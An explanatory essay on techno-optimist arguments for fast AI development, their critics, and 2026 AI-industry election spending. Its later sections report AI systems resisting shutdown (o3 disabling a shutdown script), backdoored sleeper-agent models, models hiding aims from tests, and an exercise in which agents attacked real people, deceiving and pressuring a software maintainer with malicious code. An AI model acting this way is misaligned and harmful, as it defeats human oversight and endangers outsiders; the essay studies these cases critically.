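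The physicist David Deutsch defends a bolder optimism in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that problems are inevitable but soluble. In his view, people can achieve anything the laws of physics allow once they have the right knowledge, so every evil is due to a lack of knowledge. This is a claim about what is possible, not a prediction that people will succeed. Deutsch distrusts long-range predictions because the future depends on knowledge that nobody has created yet. His principle implies that the problem of controlling superintelligence, or living safely with it, has a solution unless the laws of physics rule one out.

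Deutsch's principle that problems can be solved with the right knowledge is worth believing if the alternative is despair, because researchers who thought the problem insoluble would have no reason to work on it. But the principle doesn't guarantee that a solution will come in time. Smallpox was always soluble, yet it killed people for thousands of years before anyone found the solution. A person could accept Deutsch's principle and still answer no to von Neumann's question, "Can we produce the required adjustments with the necessary speed?" If the necessary knowledge may arrive later than the danger, the principle is as much a reason to gain time as to hurry.

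An optimistic attitude can therefore justify effort, because the mere possibility of success is often reason enough to try. Launching a system that might kill everyone is justified only if the chance of disaster is low enough, and whoever launches it is betting that it is, even if they never estimate it. If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, the bet is worth taking, judged by expected value, only when that chance is below 1%. Optimism may lower the chance by inspiring better safety work, and an estimate should take this into account. If it lowered the chance from 10% to 5%, it would have done a great deal of good, but the chance would still be too high to justify the launch.

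## How do unconditional techno-optimists argue for maximum speed?

Unconditional techno-optimists make three main arguments for developing all technology, including AI, at full speed. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues from economic growth. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online in 2022, argue from physics. The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all work, argue that nobody could stop the technology. None of these arguments starts from an estimate of how likely an AI disaster is. A person can accept one and reject the others, and the arguments contradict each other in places.

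### Growth and markets

Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, writes mostly in one-line statements that begin "We believe", but a connected argument runs through them:

1. Everything good depends on economic growth.
2. Growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resource use has sharp limits, so only technology can keep growth going for ever.
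3. Free markets develop technology better than any planner could, and direct it toward what people want.
4. Therefore people should develop technology as fast as they can and leave markets to steer it.

Andreessen supports the third step with the economist Friedrich Hayek's point that the knowledge an economy needs is scattered among buyers and sellers, so a central planner never has it. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value. The rest goes to everyone else, and Andreessen concludes that innovation in a market is philanthropic "by a 50:1 ratio".

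Most economists would accept a milder form of the first two steps. Growth has paid for much of the long improvement in health and living standards, and it could not have lasted without new technology. But this shows only that people need technology in general. It would justify developing every technology at full speed only if no technology could end growth permanently. Even someone who cared only about growth would want to avoid extinction, because it would end growth.

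Andreessen relies on markets to sort good uses from bad. He says that when a willing buyer meets a willing seller, "both sides benefit from the exchange or it doesn't happen". That is true of the buyer and seller, but their exchange can also harm other people. Economists call this harm an externality, and Romer gives the carbon from fracking as an example. The Nordhaus figure doesn't resolve this problem, because it measures only how the benefits of an invention are shared.

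With ordinary pollution, a government can tax the harm or let the victims sue. Both remedies weaken when the harm is larger than the company that causes it. Suppose that an AI company worth $1 trillion can launch a system that will probably create $100 trillion of value, of which the company would keep 2%, or $2 trillion. Suppose also that the launch has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs the world $10,000 trillion. The company cannot lose more than it is worth, so in trillions of dollars its expected gain is

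0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 1 = 1.85,

while the expected result for the world is

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405.

The company profits from a launch that is a terrible bet for everyone else. The legal economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment-proof problem" in 1986. Governments can reduce it by making companies buy insurance, but insurance also fails if the catastrophe is extinction, because no insurer or claimant would survive. The prospect of paying afterwards then doesn't restrain the company, so only a rule or charge that applies before the launch can.

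A defender of markets can reply that the company's owners would die along with everyone else, which gives them a motive for care and should frighten them more than any fine. However, an owner who thinks only of himself counts his own life and not the other eight billion, and he may believe that a rival will launch a similar system if he holds back. In that case, by holding back he forgoes the profit and doesn't become much safer.

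Andreessen concedes some limits. He writes that "we are not Utopians" and agrees with the economist Paul Collier that growth is "not a cure-all". He admits that machines take some choices away from people, but thinks material abundance gives back more. He counts monopolies, cartels and regulatory capture among his enemies. He also wants markets to generate the money for welfare and basic research, and liberal democracies to stay technologically ahead of their autocratic rivals. This makes him a conditional optimist about institutions, and also about effort, since he asks people to join in and build. His "patron saints" include Romer, and John von Neumann, who was much less sure than Andreessen that people would adapt to new technology in time.

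None of these limits is a reason to slow any particular technology. Andreessen lists "existential risk", "risk management" and the "Precautionary Principle" among the slogans of a "mass demoralization campaign". He calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He also declares that people "will always be the masters of technology". Those who fear superintelligence doubt this, and he does not argue for it in the manifesto, though he has elsewhere. His optimism therefore has conditions, but he does not require any of them to be met before AI development goes ahead at full speed.

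### The argument from physics

E/acc began on Twitter. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a pseudonymous user called Beff Jezos introduced it there in May 2022, and several people replied by asking what it was. The name is a play on effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about AI. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded the chip company Extropic. On 10 July 2022 Beff Jezos and bayeslord, another pseudonymous writer, published *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which they called a "physics-first view" of the movement. Their argument is roughly this:

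1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy (energy that can do work) and turn it into entropy (a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless).
2. Life captures energy better than dead matter, intelligence helps life to do so, and capitalism is a larger intelligence made up of many people and companies.
3. Artificial intelligence will continue the trend and carry it beyond the Earth.
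4. People should therefore help the process along and not try to control it from above.

The first step draws on the work of the physicist Jeremy England. In 2013 England, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a lower limit on the heat that anything must give off when it copies itself. He built on a result by Gavin Crooks that compares a process with the same process run backwards. For a system in contact with surroundings at a steady temperature *T*,

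P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(*Q*/*kT*),

where *Q* is the heat that the process releases into the surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. If a process releases heat equal to 20 times *kT*, it is about 485 million times as likely as its exact reverse. This is why a bacterium that has split in two does not merge back into one, and why the splitting has to release heat. England later proposed that matter under a steady supply of energy, such as light, may settle into arrangements that absorb the energy well, because the changes it undergoes while absorbing a lot are hard to undo. He called this "dissipative adaptation".

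Beff Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy. The formula does not support so broad a claim, because it compares a process with its own reverse. It can't be used to predict which of two different processes will happen, such as whether a hillside will get a wildfire or a growing forest, or how quickly. Both of those release heat and are very hard to reverse. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* describes the supposed principle at the centre of e/acc as favouring ever more complex, intelligent and productive life. England's work is about heat and reversibility, and drawing conclusions from it about markets and AI would require much more evidence.

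E/acc supporters often measure progress on the Kardashev scale, which the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 to rank civilisations by the energy they use. A Type I civilisation commands roughly the energy available on its planet, a Type II civilisation that of its star and a Type III civilisation that of its galaxy. Carl Sagan turned the types into a continuous scale,

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) / 10,

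where *P* is power in watts. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which gives a *K* of about 0.73. Andreessen wants everyone to reach the American level of energy use and then multiply it by a thousand, which would take the present population to about 1.1. The scale is a reasonable way to look for distant civilisations. As a measure of success it has an obvious gap, because a galaxy full of machines with no feelings would score just as well as a galaxy full of happy people.

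The idea of capitalism as an intelligence comes from Nick Land, a British philosopher who in the 1990s described capital and technology as one runaway process. Beff Jezos and bayeslord credit him in a footnote, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. Land did not expect the process to benefit people. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. Andreessen adopts Land's idea but disagrees about its effect on people, insisting that the machine "serves us."

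### From what tends to happen to what ought to happen

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that use more and more energy, it would not follow that anyone should help. People get weaker as they age, but that doesn't give doctors a reason to speed up the process. A reader made a similar point in a comment under the *Notes*, imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things.

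Beff Jezos and bayeslord move from fact to duty when they write that e/acc aims to follow the "will of the universe". They also change what the universe is supposed to favour, from matter that turns free energy into entropy, near the beginning, to civilisations that turn free energy into "utility", meaning what is useful or wanted, when they describe its will. Stars make entropy without making anything useful. The Sun gives off about twenty trillion times as much power as humanity uses, so civilisation would hardly count if the goal were to spread out energy. Utility is a much more attractive goal, but the physics gives no reason to think that the universe favours it.

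Beff Jezos and bayeslord have a reply that does not depend on any cosmic will. They argue that civilisations compete and that those which adapt outgrow those which stand still, so trying to keep humanity in "a static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure". This makes e/acc practical advice for anyone who wants life and intelligence to last. The advice is sound against a plan to freeze technology for ever, but less helpful against a plan to delay one dangerous technology, because a civilisation can adapt in other ways in the meantime. People who want to last also have no reason to speed up a process if something else will replace them.

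The *Notes* also contain an argument against central control that could be made without the thermodynamics. In 1930 the biologist Ronald Fisher proved that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the variance in fitness (strictly, the part inherited additively). Beff Jezos and bayeslord infer that a society should allow as much variety and experiment as possible. Suppose half of an economy grows by 10% a year and the other half does not grow. The average growth rate starts at 5% and rises by about a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, because the growing half becomes a larger share of the economy. Regulators who forced every firm to grow at 5% would stop that rise.

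Selection of this kind works only if one competitor's failure does not destroy the others. When a bad restaurant closes, the good ones take its customers. If one bad restaurant could poison the whole city, more variety would mean more danger, and no good restaurants would be left to benefit. Fisher's theorem does not cover that case, which is the one that people who fear AI have in mind.

Verdon defended his view in a long debate with Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, which the podcast *Machine Learning Street Talk* released in early 2024. Leahy challenged his confidence in markets and argued that such rapid advances need regulation. Verdon warned against too much legislation and central control, and stressed the value of institutions that can adapt. Much of their disagreement was therefore about who should hold power over AI, and physics has little bearing on that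 question. Verdon's fear that a few people might come to control AI is a serious one, and many who reject the rest of e/acc share it, including Buterin, who debated him in 2026. But that fear is a reason to spread power out, which is different from building AI as fast as possible.

### Does e/acc value human survival?

The founders of e/acc and some of their best-known supporters describe its aims differently. Beff Jezos and bayeslord write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". They say that some in the movement, Beff included, are "post-humanists", and that consciousness will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. They consider it "counter-productive" for anyone who wants more intelligence in the universe to stay "perpetually anchored to the human form". Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator,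 is quoted in Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023) as saying that e/acc cares deeply about "creating as much human abundance as possible". Xenogothic, a writer from the older accelerationist scene that followed Land, was amused, having always thought of e/acc as a centrist version of accelerationism.

Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) reads the founders more harshly, arguing that if one takes the idea of AGI seriously, e/acc's aim is to speed up "the replacement and extinction of humanity by machines". This goes further than what the founders said. A consciousness that moves into a machine might be a copy of a living person's mind, and some people would call that survival. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz that collects reactions to the movement, includes the remark that it is "literally entirely false" to accuse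 Beff of not caring about consciousness.

In that reaction, the real disagreement is over another line of the *Notes*, where Beff Jezos and bayeslord say there is "no need to worry" about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because conscious ones will have an evolutionary advantage and outcompete them. They offer no evidence that consciousness gives a machine that advantage. If it does not, a race to build the most capable systems could end with a universe full of activity and nobody to enjoy it, which would be a disaster by e/acc's own standards.

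The founders' comparison with evolution has a similar weakness. They point out that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared the branches growing from it. That is true, but most of those ancestors are extinct. A Neanderthal who understood what was coming would have had good reason to fear modern humans, whatever they later achieved. Judging by the *Notes*, the founders value the spread of conscious intelligence and care about human survival mainly as a means to it. Tan and Andreessen want humans to prosper, so they cannot use the founders' argument without adding a reason to think the process will keep benefiting people once it no longer depends on them.

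### The argument from inevitability

The founders of Mechanize do not need the universe to be kind or markets to be wise. In *What Technology Wants* (2010), the writer Kevin Kelly had already argued from the many cases in which several people invented the same thing at once. In its chapter on the subject, Kelly (2010), in *Convergence*, suggests that if we could rerun history, the same inventions would appear in much the same order. He adds that this direction is independent of human inventors only "to a certain extent". Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, drop most of that caution. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which people can dam for a while but cannot keep from the valley floor. Their argument runs as follows:

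1. Inventions appear soon after the things they depend on, whoever happens to be looking.
2. People can delay or regulate a technology that offers quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages, but they cannot do without it for good.
3. AI that does whole jobs without human help will offer such advantages.
4. Therefore someone will build it, and the only choice is whether to hasten it or wait for others.

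To support the first step, they note that Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886, and that lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. They also note that the Aztecs had irrigation, street grids, tax officials and standing armies much like Spain's, although the two societies had been separated for more than ten thousand years. As a modern example, they estimate that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available in about 2020, and OpenAI trained it in 2022.

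These cases show that many inventions do not depend on one particular genius. They are weaker evidence that the whole path is fixed, because a list of things people invented twice omits everything they could have invented but did not. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago observes that Mesoamericans put wheels on children's toys but never used them for transport, although they built excellent roads. He also argues that modern AI owes much to choices that were not the obvious commercial ones, such as Google's decision to publish its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Barnett and colleagues could answer that such choices change the date of an invention by a few years at most. That may be true, but a few years could matter a lot if people need them to make AI safe.

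The second step depends on the record of technologies that governments have tried to hold back. Barnett and colleagues list several failures, including Catholic monarchies' attempts to control printing, Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, and American restrictions on strong encryption in the 1990s. They also address the best-known apparent successes. They say countries could turn away from nuclear power because coal and gas did the same job at a similar price. Human cloning seems to them "a genuine counterexample", but they note that it would take decades or centuries to give a country any advantage and has been possible for only about one generation.

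This is a fair point about cloning. The ban has held, and the related taboo on editing the genes of future children has mostly held too. When the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had done such editing, other scientists condemned him and a court sent him to prison. But few governments or companies had much to gain from either technology. AI could bring enormous profits and military power, so people giving up cloning is weak evidence that they would give up AI.

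Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, since they offer an advantage that nothing else can match. Barnett and colleagues count them as a failure of control because many countries built them, but the record is more mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Today nine do. South Africa built a few and dismantled them, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the ones they inherited from the Soviet Union, and rich countries such as Germany and Japan could have built them but have not. Barnett and colleagues can fit some of these countries into their theory, because an American promise of protection served as a kind of substitute. Still, governments slowed the spread of the most powerful weapon in history for eighty years. They did not prevent its invention, though, and with superintelligence a single reckless builder might be enough to cause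 a catastrophe. The nuclear record therefore gives some hope of delaying and controlling the technology, but less hope of stopping it.

Barnett and colleagues accept that people can sometimes delay or regulate a powerful technology, and delay may be all that most of the critics need. Königs's pessimist, who sees a 20% chance of extinction, could agree that somebody will eventually build superintelligence and still want it to come after researchers have learned to align it. Showing that she should prefer it sooner requires a further premise that speed is good. Barnett and colleagues supply one by arguing that full automation would bring abundance and cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives. That argument is no stronger if automation is inevitable. They are also writing about human labour, and do not discuss extinction.

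Drago mainly objects that no evidence could count against the theory. If people hold a technology back, the theory's defenders can say that the advantage was not decisive, or that not enough time has passed. He points instead to renewable energy, which governments subsidised for years before it could compete with coal, because they saw the harm coal was doing. He also notes that Mechanize ends its essay by inviting readers to apply for a job. A company that needs talented engineers to hasten automation evidently thinks that engineers' choices affect at least the timing. Kulveit adds in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* that humanity, though not very coordinated at present, could become better at acting together, and that a civilisation that learned to act deliberately could choose among technologies.

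In *You Better Mechanize*, Mowshowitz thinks the founders' decision makes sense given their beliefs, which he rejects. He says they expect AGI to be relatively far off and the problems to be remarkably easy, and do not mind some outcomes that he minds very much. If he is right, the disagreement is mostly about risk and values, and the claim of inevitability matters less than it seems. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to the political use of such claims, because people who present a technology as inevitable can treat human dignity as something that has to give way.

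Andreessen cannot easily use this argument either. He ends his manifesto with the line "the future is open, not predetermined", which he credits to David Deutsch, whereas Barnett and colleagues write that the course of civilisation is "predetermined" to a first approximation. On their view, he has little reason to fear the regulators he attacks, since regulators can only delay technology. But if the future is open, people can steer technology, and Andreessen needs to explain why they should not steer it away from danger.

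### Leading the Future and the 2026 elections

Some of the same people have tried to turn their views into law. In August 2025 they launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it does not coordinate with candidates). *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reported that the group had raised $100 million and meant to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna jointly gave the same amount, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). The group wants light regulation and a single national standard that would override state laws. This is a more modest aim than maximum speed, and a donor can support it without believing anything in the manifesto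 or the *Notes*.

A rival network, Public First, campaigns for stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the network's donors include Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who gave $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that the money did not go to elections. Counting both sides, AI companies and their leaders gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that do not name their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 seats in Congress.

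The most expensive fight was the Democratic primary in New York's 12th district in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Leading the Future had shown that opposing it could hurt a candidate, but it had not gained an obvious ally.

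It was more cautious after that. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The industry's largest spending on a close race was in South Carolina, where Leading the Future's Republican arm and a super PAC that supports data centres spent $4.8 million to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won 51.1% to 46.7%.

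| Race | Candidate | Supporting network and amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (Republican) | Leading the Future and a data-centre super PAC, $4.8 million | Lost |
| Montana, 1st district | Aaron Flint (Republican) | Leading the Future, $590,000 | Lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Leading the Future, $260,000 | Won |
| Florida, 25th district | Scott Singer (Republican) | Public First, $857,000 | Lost |
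| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Public First, $274,000 | Won |

Both networks backed losers, so the results were not a clear victory for the advocates of regulation. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, includes the cryptocurrency industry's spending, for a total of $250 million, and finds that most of the money in competitive races went to candidates who lost. Voters were not judging the arguments for speed either. Many were angry about data centres, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that this anger helped the Democrats win Congress. Some of the advertisements were also hard to connect with any view of AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found one that praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", Donald Trump's movement, and another that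 praised a Republican in Texas as a "MAGA warrior".

Leading the Future finished the elections with just over $20 million in the bank, but its donors may be less eager to give next time. Stan (2026) reported in October, in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff he had no plans to give a second $25 million. The same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

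## Why do some techno-optimists doubt that AI could end humanity?

People who argue for maximum speed mostly don't discuss the fear of extinction, but some optimists answer it directly, including Andreessen in an essay he published four months before his manifesto. If they are right that AI will not take control from people, the main reason to treat it differently from other technologies disappears.

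### The argument they reject

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the core of the argument for AI takeover in 2008, and Bostrom developed it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a company builds an AI system far more capable than people, and training leaves it with a goal that differs from the one its developers had in mind. The system need not hate anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money, computing power and influence, and a system cannot reach its goal if people switch it off or change the goal first. It would therefore have a reason to gain power and to prevent interference, and because it was better than people at planning, persuasion and engineering, it would also have the means. People might die because the system used the resources they need, or they might live on with no say over the future. The argument has four premises:

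1. Developers will build AI systems that are far more capable than people and that pursue goals over long periods.
2. Some of these systems will have goals that nobody intended.
3. Almost any such goal gives a system a reason to gain power and to avoid correction.
4. A system of this kind could take control and keep it before anyone could correct it.

The argument fails if any premise is false, and the optimists disagree about which one to attack. Besides Andreessen, the best-known critics are the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on neural networks.

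| Critics | Premise they mainly attack | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen | 1 (AI will pursue goals) | A machine is not alive and wants nothing. |
| LeCun | 2 and 3 (unintended goals, and the pursuit of power) | Engineers can choose safe objectives, and the urge to dominate comes from evolution. |
| Belrose and Pope | 2 (unintended goals) | Developers can inspect and adjust an AI far more thoroughly than anyone can a person. |
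| Narayanan and Kapoor | 4 (takeover beyond correction) | People adopt AI slowly and can control it without perfect alignment. |

### Does a machine want anything?

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a category error, and he thinks AI is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He argues that animals fight to survive because billions of years of evolution shaped them that way, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control.

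But the takeover argument does not require AI to be alive or to feel desire. A chess program feels nothing, yet its king is very hard to trap because its programmers built it to find winning moves. Developers now train AI agents to work toward an objective over many steps and to try another route when one fails. Whether or not we call this wanting, it can have the same effect on anyone in the way. Andreessen could make the weaker claim that AI has only the goals people give it. That is more plausible, but it is true only if training reliably produces the goals people intended.

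He also complains that the fear is unscientific, because the people who hold it cannot name a test that would prove them wrong. Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would kill everyone, which makes the debate harder to settle, but researchers can test the premises on weaker systems. In May 2025, for example, the research group Palisade gave OpenAI's o3 model a series of maths problems and warned it that a script would shut it down partway through. In 7 of 100 runs the model disabled the script, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow the shutdown. It disabled the script far more often when Palisade left out that instruction.

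Premise 3 holds that a system will avoid shutdown because shutdown gets in the way of its task. An optimist can reasonably say that o3 had no wish to live and that its training had simply rewarded it for finishing problems, but the premise requires nothing more than that.

Andreessen's remaining argument is about motives. He borrows the economists' story of "Baptists and bootleggers", in which sincere reformers demanded the American ban on alcohol and criminals profited from it. In his view, the AI bootleggers are company heads who would gain from rules that keep out competitors, and people whose salaries depend on alarm. Such motives are worth considering when a large AI company proposes a licensing system, but they have no bearing on whether the premises of the case for AI risk are true. The argument also applies equally to Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI. Hinton, by contrast, left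 Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger.

### Can developers choose the goals?

LeCun accepts that machines will one day be more intelligent than people and will have objectives. In a 2019 article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence and the drive to dominate are separate. Social animals evolved the drive because it helped them survive and breed, and engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

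The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied to LeCun in a public exchange that year that a machine does not need a survival instinct to protect itself. He argued that a robot sent to fetch coffee cannot do so if it stops working, so it has a reason to keep itself running. LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards.

He has since described how he would add them, under the name "objective-driven AI". The system would predict what each possible plan *p* would lead to and choose the plan with the lowest total cost,

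*C*(*p*) = *T*(*p*) + *G*(*p*),

where *T*(*p*) measures how far the plan falls short of the task and *G*(*p*) is a penalty for breaking a guardrail, such as a rule against hurting people. Engineers would fix the guardrails in place so that the system could not learn its way out of them. LeCun expects them to improve the guardrails by trial and error, much as earlier engineers made jet engines reliable.

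The difficulty is in *G*. No sensor measures "hurting people", so the system has to judge harm with a model that it or its developers have trained, and any such model makes mistakes. Suppose the guardrail misses one harmful plan in a million. A planner that compares ten million harmful plans will find about ten that carry no penalty, and if one of those does the task better than every harmless plan, the planner will choose it. A more capable planner searches more widely and finds more of these mistakes. OpenAI's boat similarly went wrong by finding a route to a high score that its trainers had not thought to rule out.

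LeCun's reassurance also applies to a kind of AI that the leading companies are not building. He thinks large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence, and he left Meta in 2025 to develop an alternative. If he is wrong and agents based on language models become superintelligent, they will not have the guardrails he proposes.

In *AI is easy to control* (2023), Belrose and Pope defend the methods that developers already use by comparing controlling AI with controlling people. A parent or an employer can only watch what someone does and reward or punish it, whereas a developer can read every number in a neural network and calculate how to change each one. Developers can also copy the system, reset it and run the same experiment thousands of times. Belrose and Pope put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%, as Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, notes in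 *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*.

Their case relies on the way developers train neural networks. At each step, a program measures the system's error on some examples and adjusts every adjustable number, or weight, *w*, in the direction that reduces the error:

new *w* = old *w* − *η* × (slope of the error with respect to *w*),

where *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Belrose and Pope argue that a secret plan to harm people could hardly survive millions of these adjustments. The plan would occupy parts of the network that could be doing useful work, and training would gradually turn those parts to better use. They also think that AI picks up human values early and easily, because the text it learns from is full of them.

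This could fail because the slope in the formula depends only on the error in training. If a system behaved perfectly in training because it was waiting for a better opportunity, its error would be no higher than an honest system's, and training would push against the plan only because it wastes a little capacity. Byrnes points out that a person can keep a secret desire for years without the brain overwriting it.

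Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested part of this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behavior. Belrose and Pope can fairly reply that the researchers trained the behavior in deliberately. The experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove a hidden behavior, but not that ordinary training produces one.

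Although researchers can read every weight, they are still far from fully understanding what the weights do together. *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* adds that experiments may also fail to show what an AI would do in the real world. If an AI is intelligent enough and already has different aims, developers may be unable to convince it that a simulation is the real world, where it could finally take over. Repeating a test many times would then show only how the AI behaves in tests.

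### Can people keep control without perfect alignment?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept more of the takeover argument than the other critics do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained under human control. They distinguish inventing AI methods from building useful products, and both from the slow process of people and organisations changing how they work. Factories took decades to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Hospitals, banks and power companies have good reasons to be even slower with AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to have time to notice problems and fix them.

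They also argue that a capable AI system is not necessarily a powerful one, because it can do only what its access to money, machines and computer networks allows, and people decide how much access to give it. Alignment is therefore one safeguard among many. An operator can give a system only the permissions it needs, record what it does, require human approval for important steps and install automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading when a stock market crashes. Engineers have long used such methods to get dependable results from parts that sometimes fail.

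These techno-optimists also doubt that a badly misaligned system would get far enough to be dangerous. They argue that one that followed instructions too literally, or took resources it did not need, would fail at many small jobs before anyone trusted it with a large one. They regard deception by AI as a serious engineering problem but expect developers to find and fix it along the way.

The argument is weakest in assuming that AI needs wide adoption before it can do great harm. AI companies use their newest models in their own laboratories, often with generous access, long before hospitals do. If those models helped to design their successors, AI could become much more capable while the rest of the economy was still adjusting. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor may be closer to right than wrong about the labour market in 2035, but objects to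 their inferring from gradual effects that AI is like earlier technologies, since the effects may be gradual only at first. Competition could also lead companies to loosen their controls, because every approval step and restricted permission makes a system slower and less useful than a rival's.

In a companion essay in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later, they published a list of shared conclusions with Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, whose scenario *AI 2027* describes a takeover within a few years. Both sides agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that a very strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. The thesis is therefore partly a forecast that such AI will not arrive soon, and anyone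 who doubts the forecast has less reason to be reassured. Kapoor was still defending the thesis in January 2026, at an event advertised in Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026).

### Do models pursue ends that nobody intended?

When Andreessen and LeCun made their arguments, there was little evidence about how advanced AI agents behave when they work alone for hours. There is much more now, including a striking case from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In July 2026, AISI gave seven models a cybersecurity exercise in which they had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and ran it 122 times.

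In 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the exercise that targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the change. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

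AISI's set-up made such conduct more likely. Its staff had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. They had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible by legitimate means. But Mythos 5 also went out of bounds in some runs where it could have succeeded legitimately.

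An optimist might suspect that the model mistook real people for characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. The more they added, the more often the model said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. But when they let it continue the task instead, it attacked in every run they observed. It still attacked in 3 of 25 runs after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK".

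This result is awkward for Belrose and Pope. They were right that a model would learn what people regard as harmful, but Mythos 5 did not act on that knowledge in a long and difficult task. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning" because the model often gave bad reasons for believing the maintainer was simulated, and they did not see it give equally bad reasons for believing the maintainer was real.

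The incident is weaker evidence that AI develops goals of its own. Mythos 5 was trying to finish the exercise that AISI had set, though nobody intended the means it used. The incident therefore supports premise 3 more clearly than premise 2, because the agent deceived people and sought access it did not have to complete an ordinary assignment. It showed no sign of an ambition that would outlast the assignment.

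Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated scenarios, ran eight models through them, and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model family | Share of runs with an attempted attack, from earlier to later versions |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | 60% (Mythos 5), 0.3% (Mythos 5.1) |
| Claude Opus | 8% (Opus 4.8), 1% (Opus 5), 0% (Opus 5.5) |
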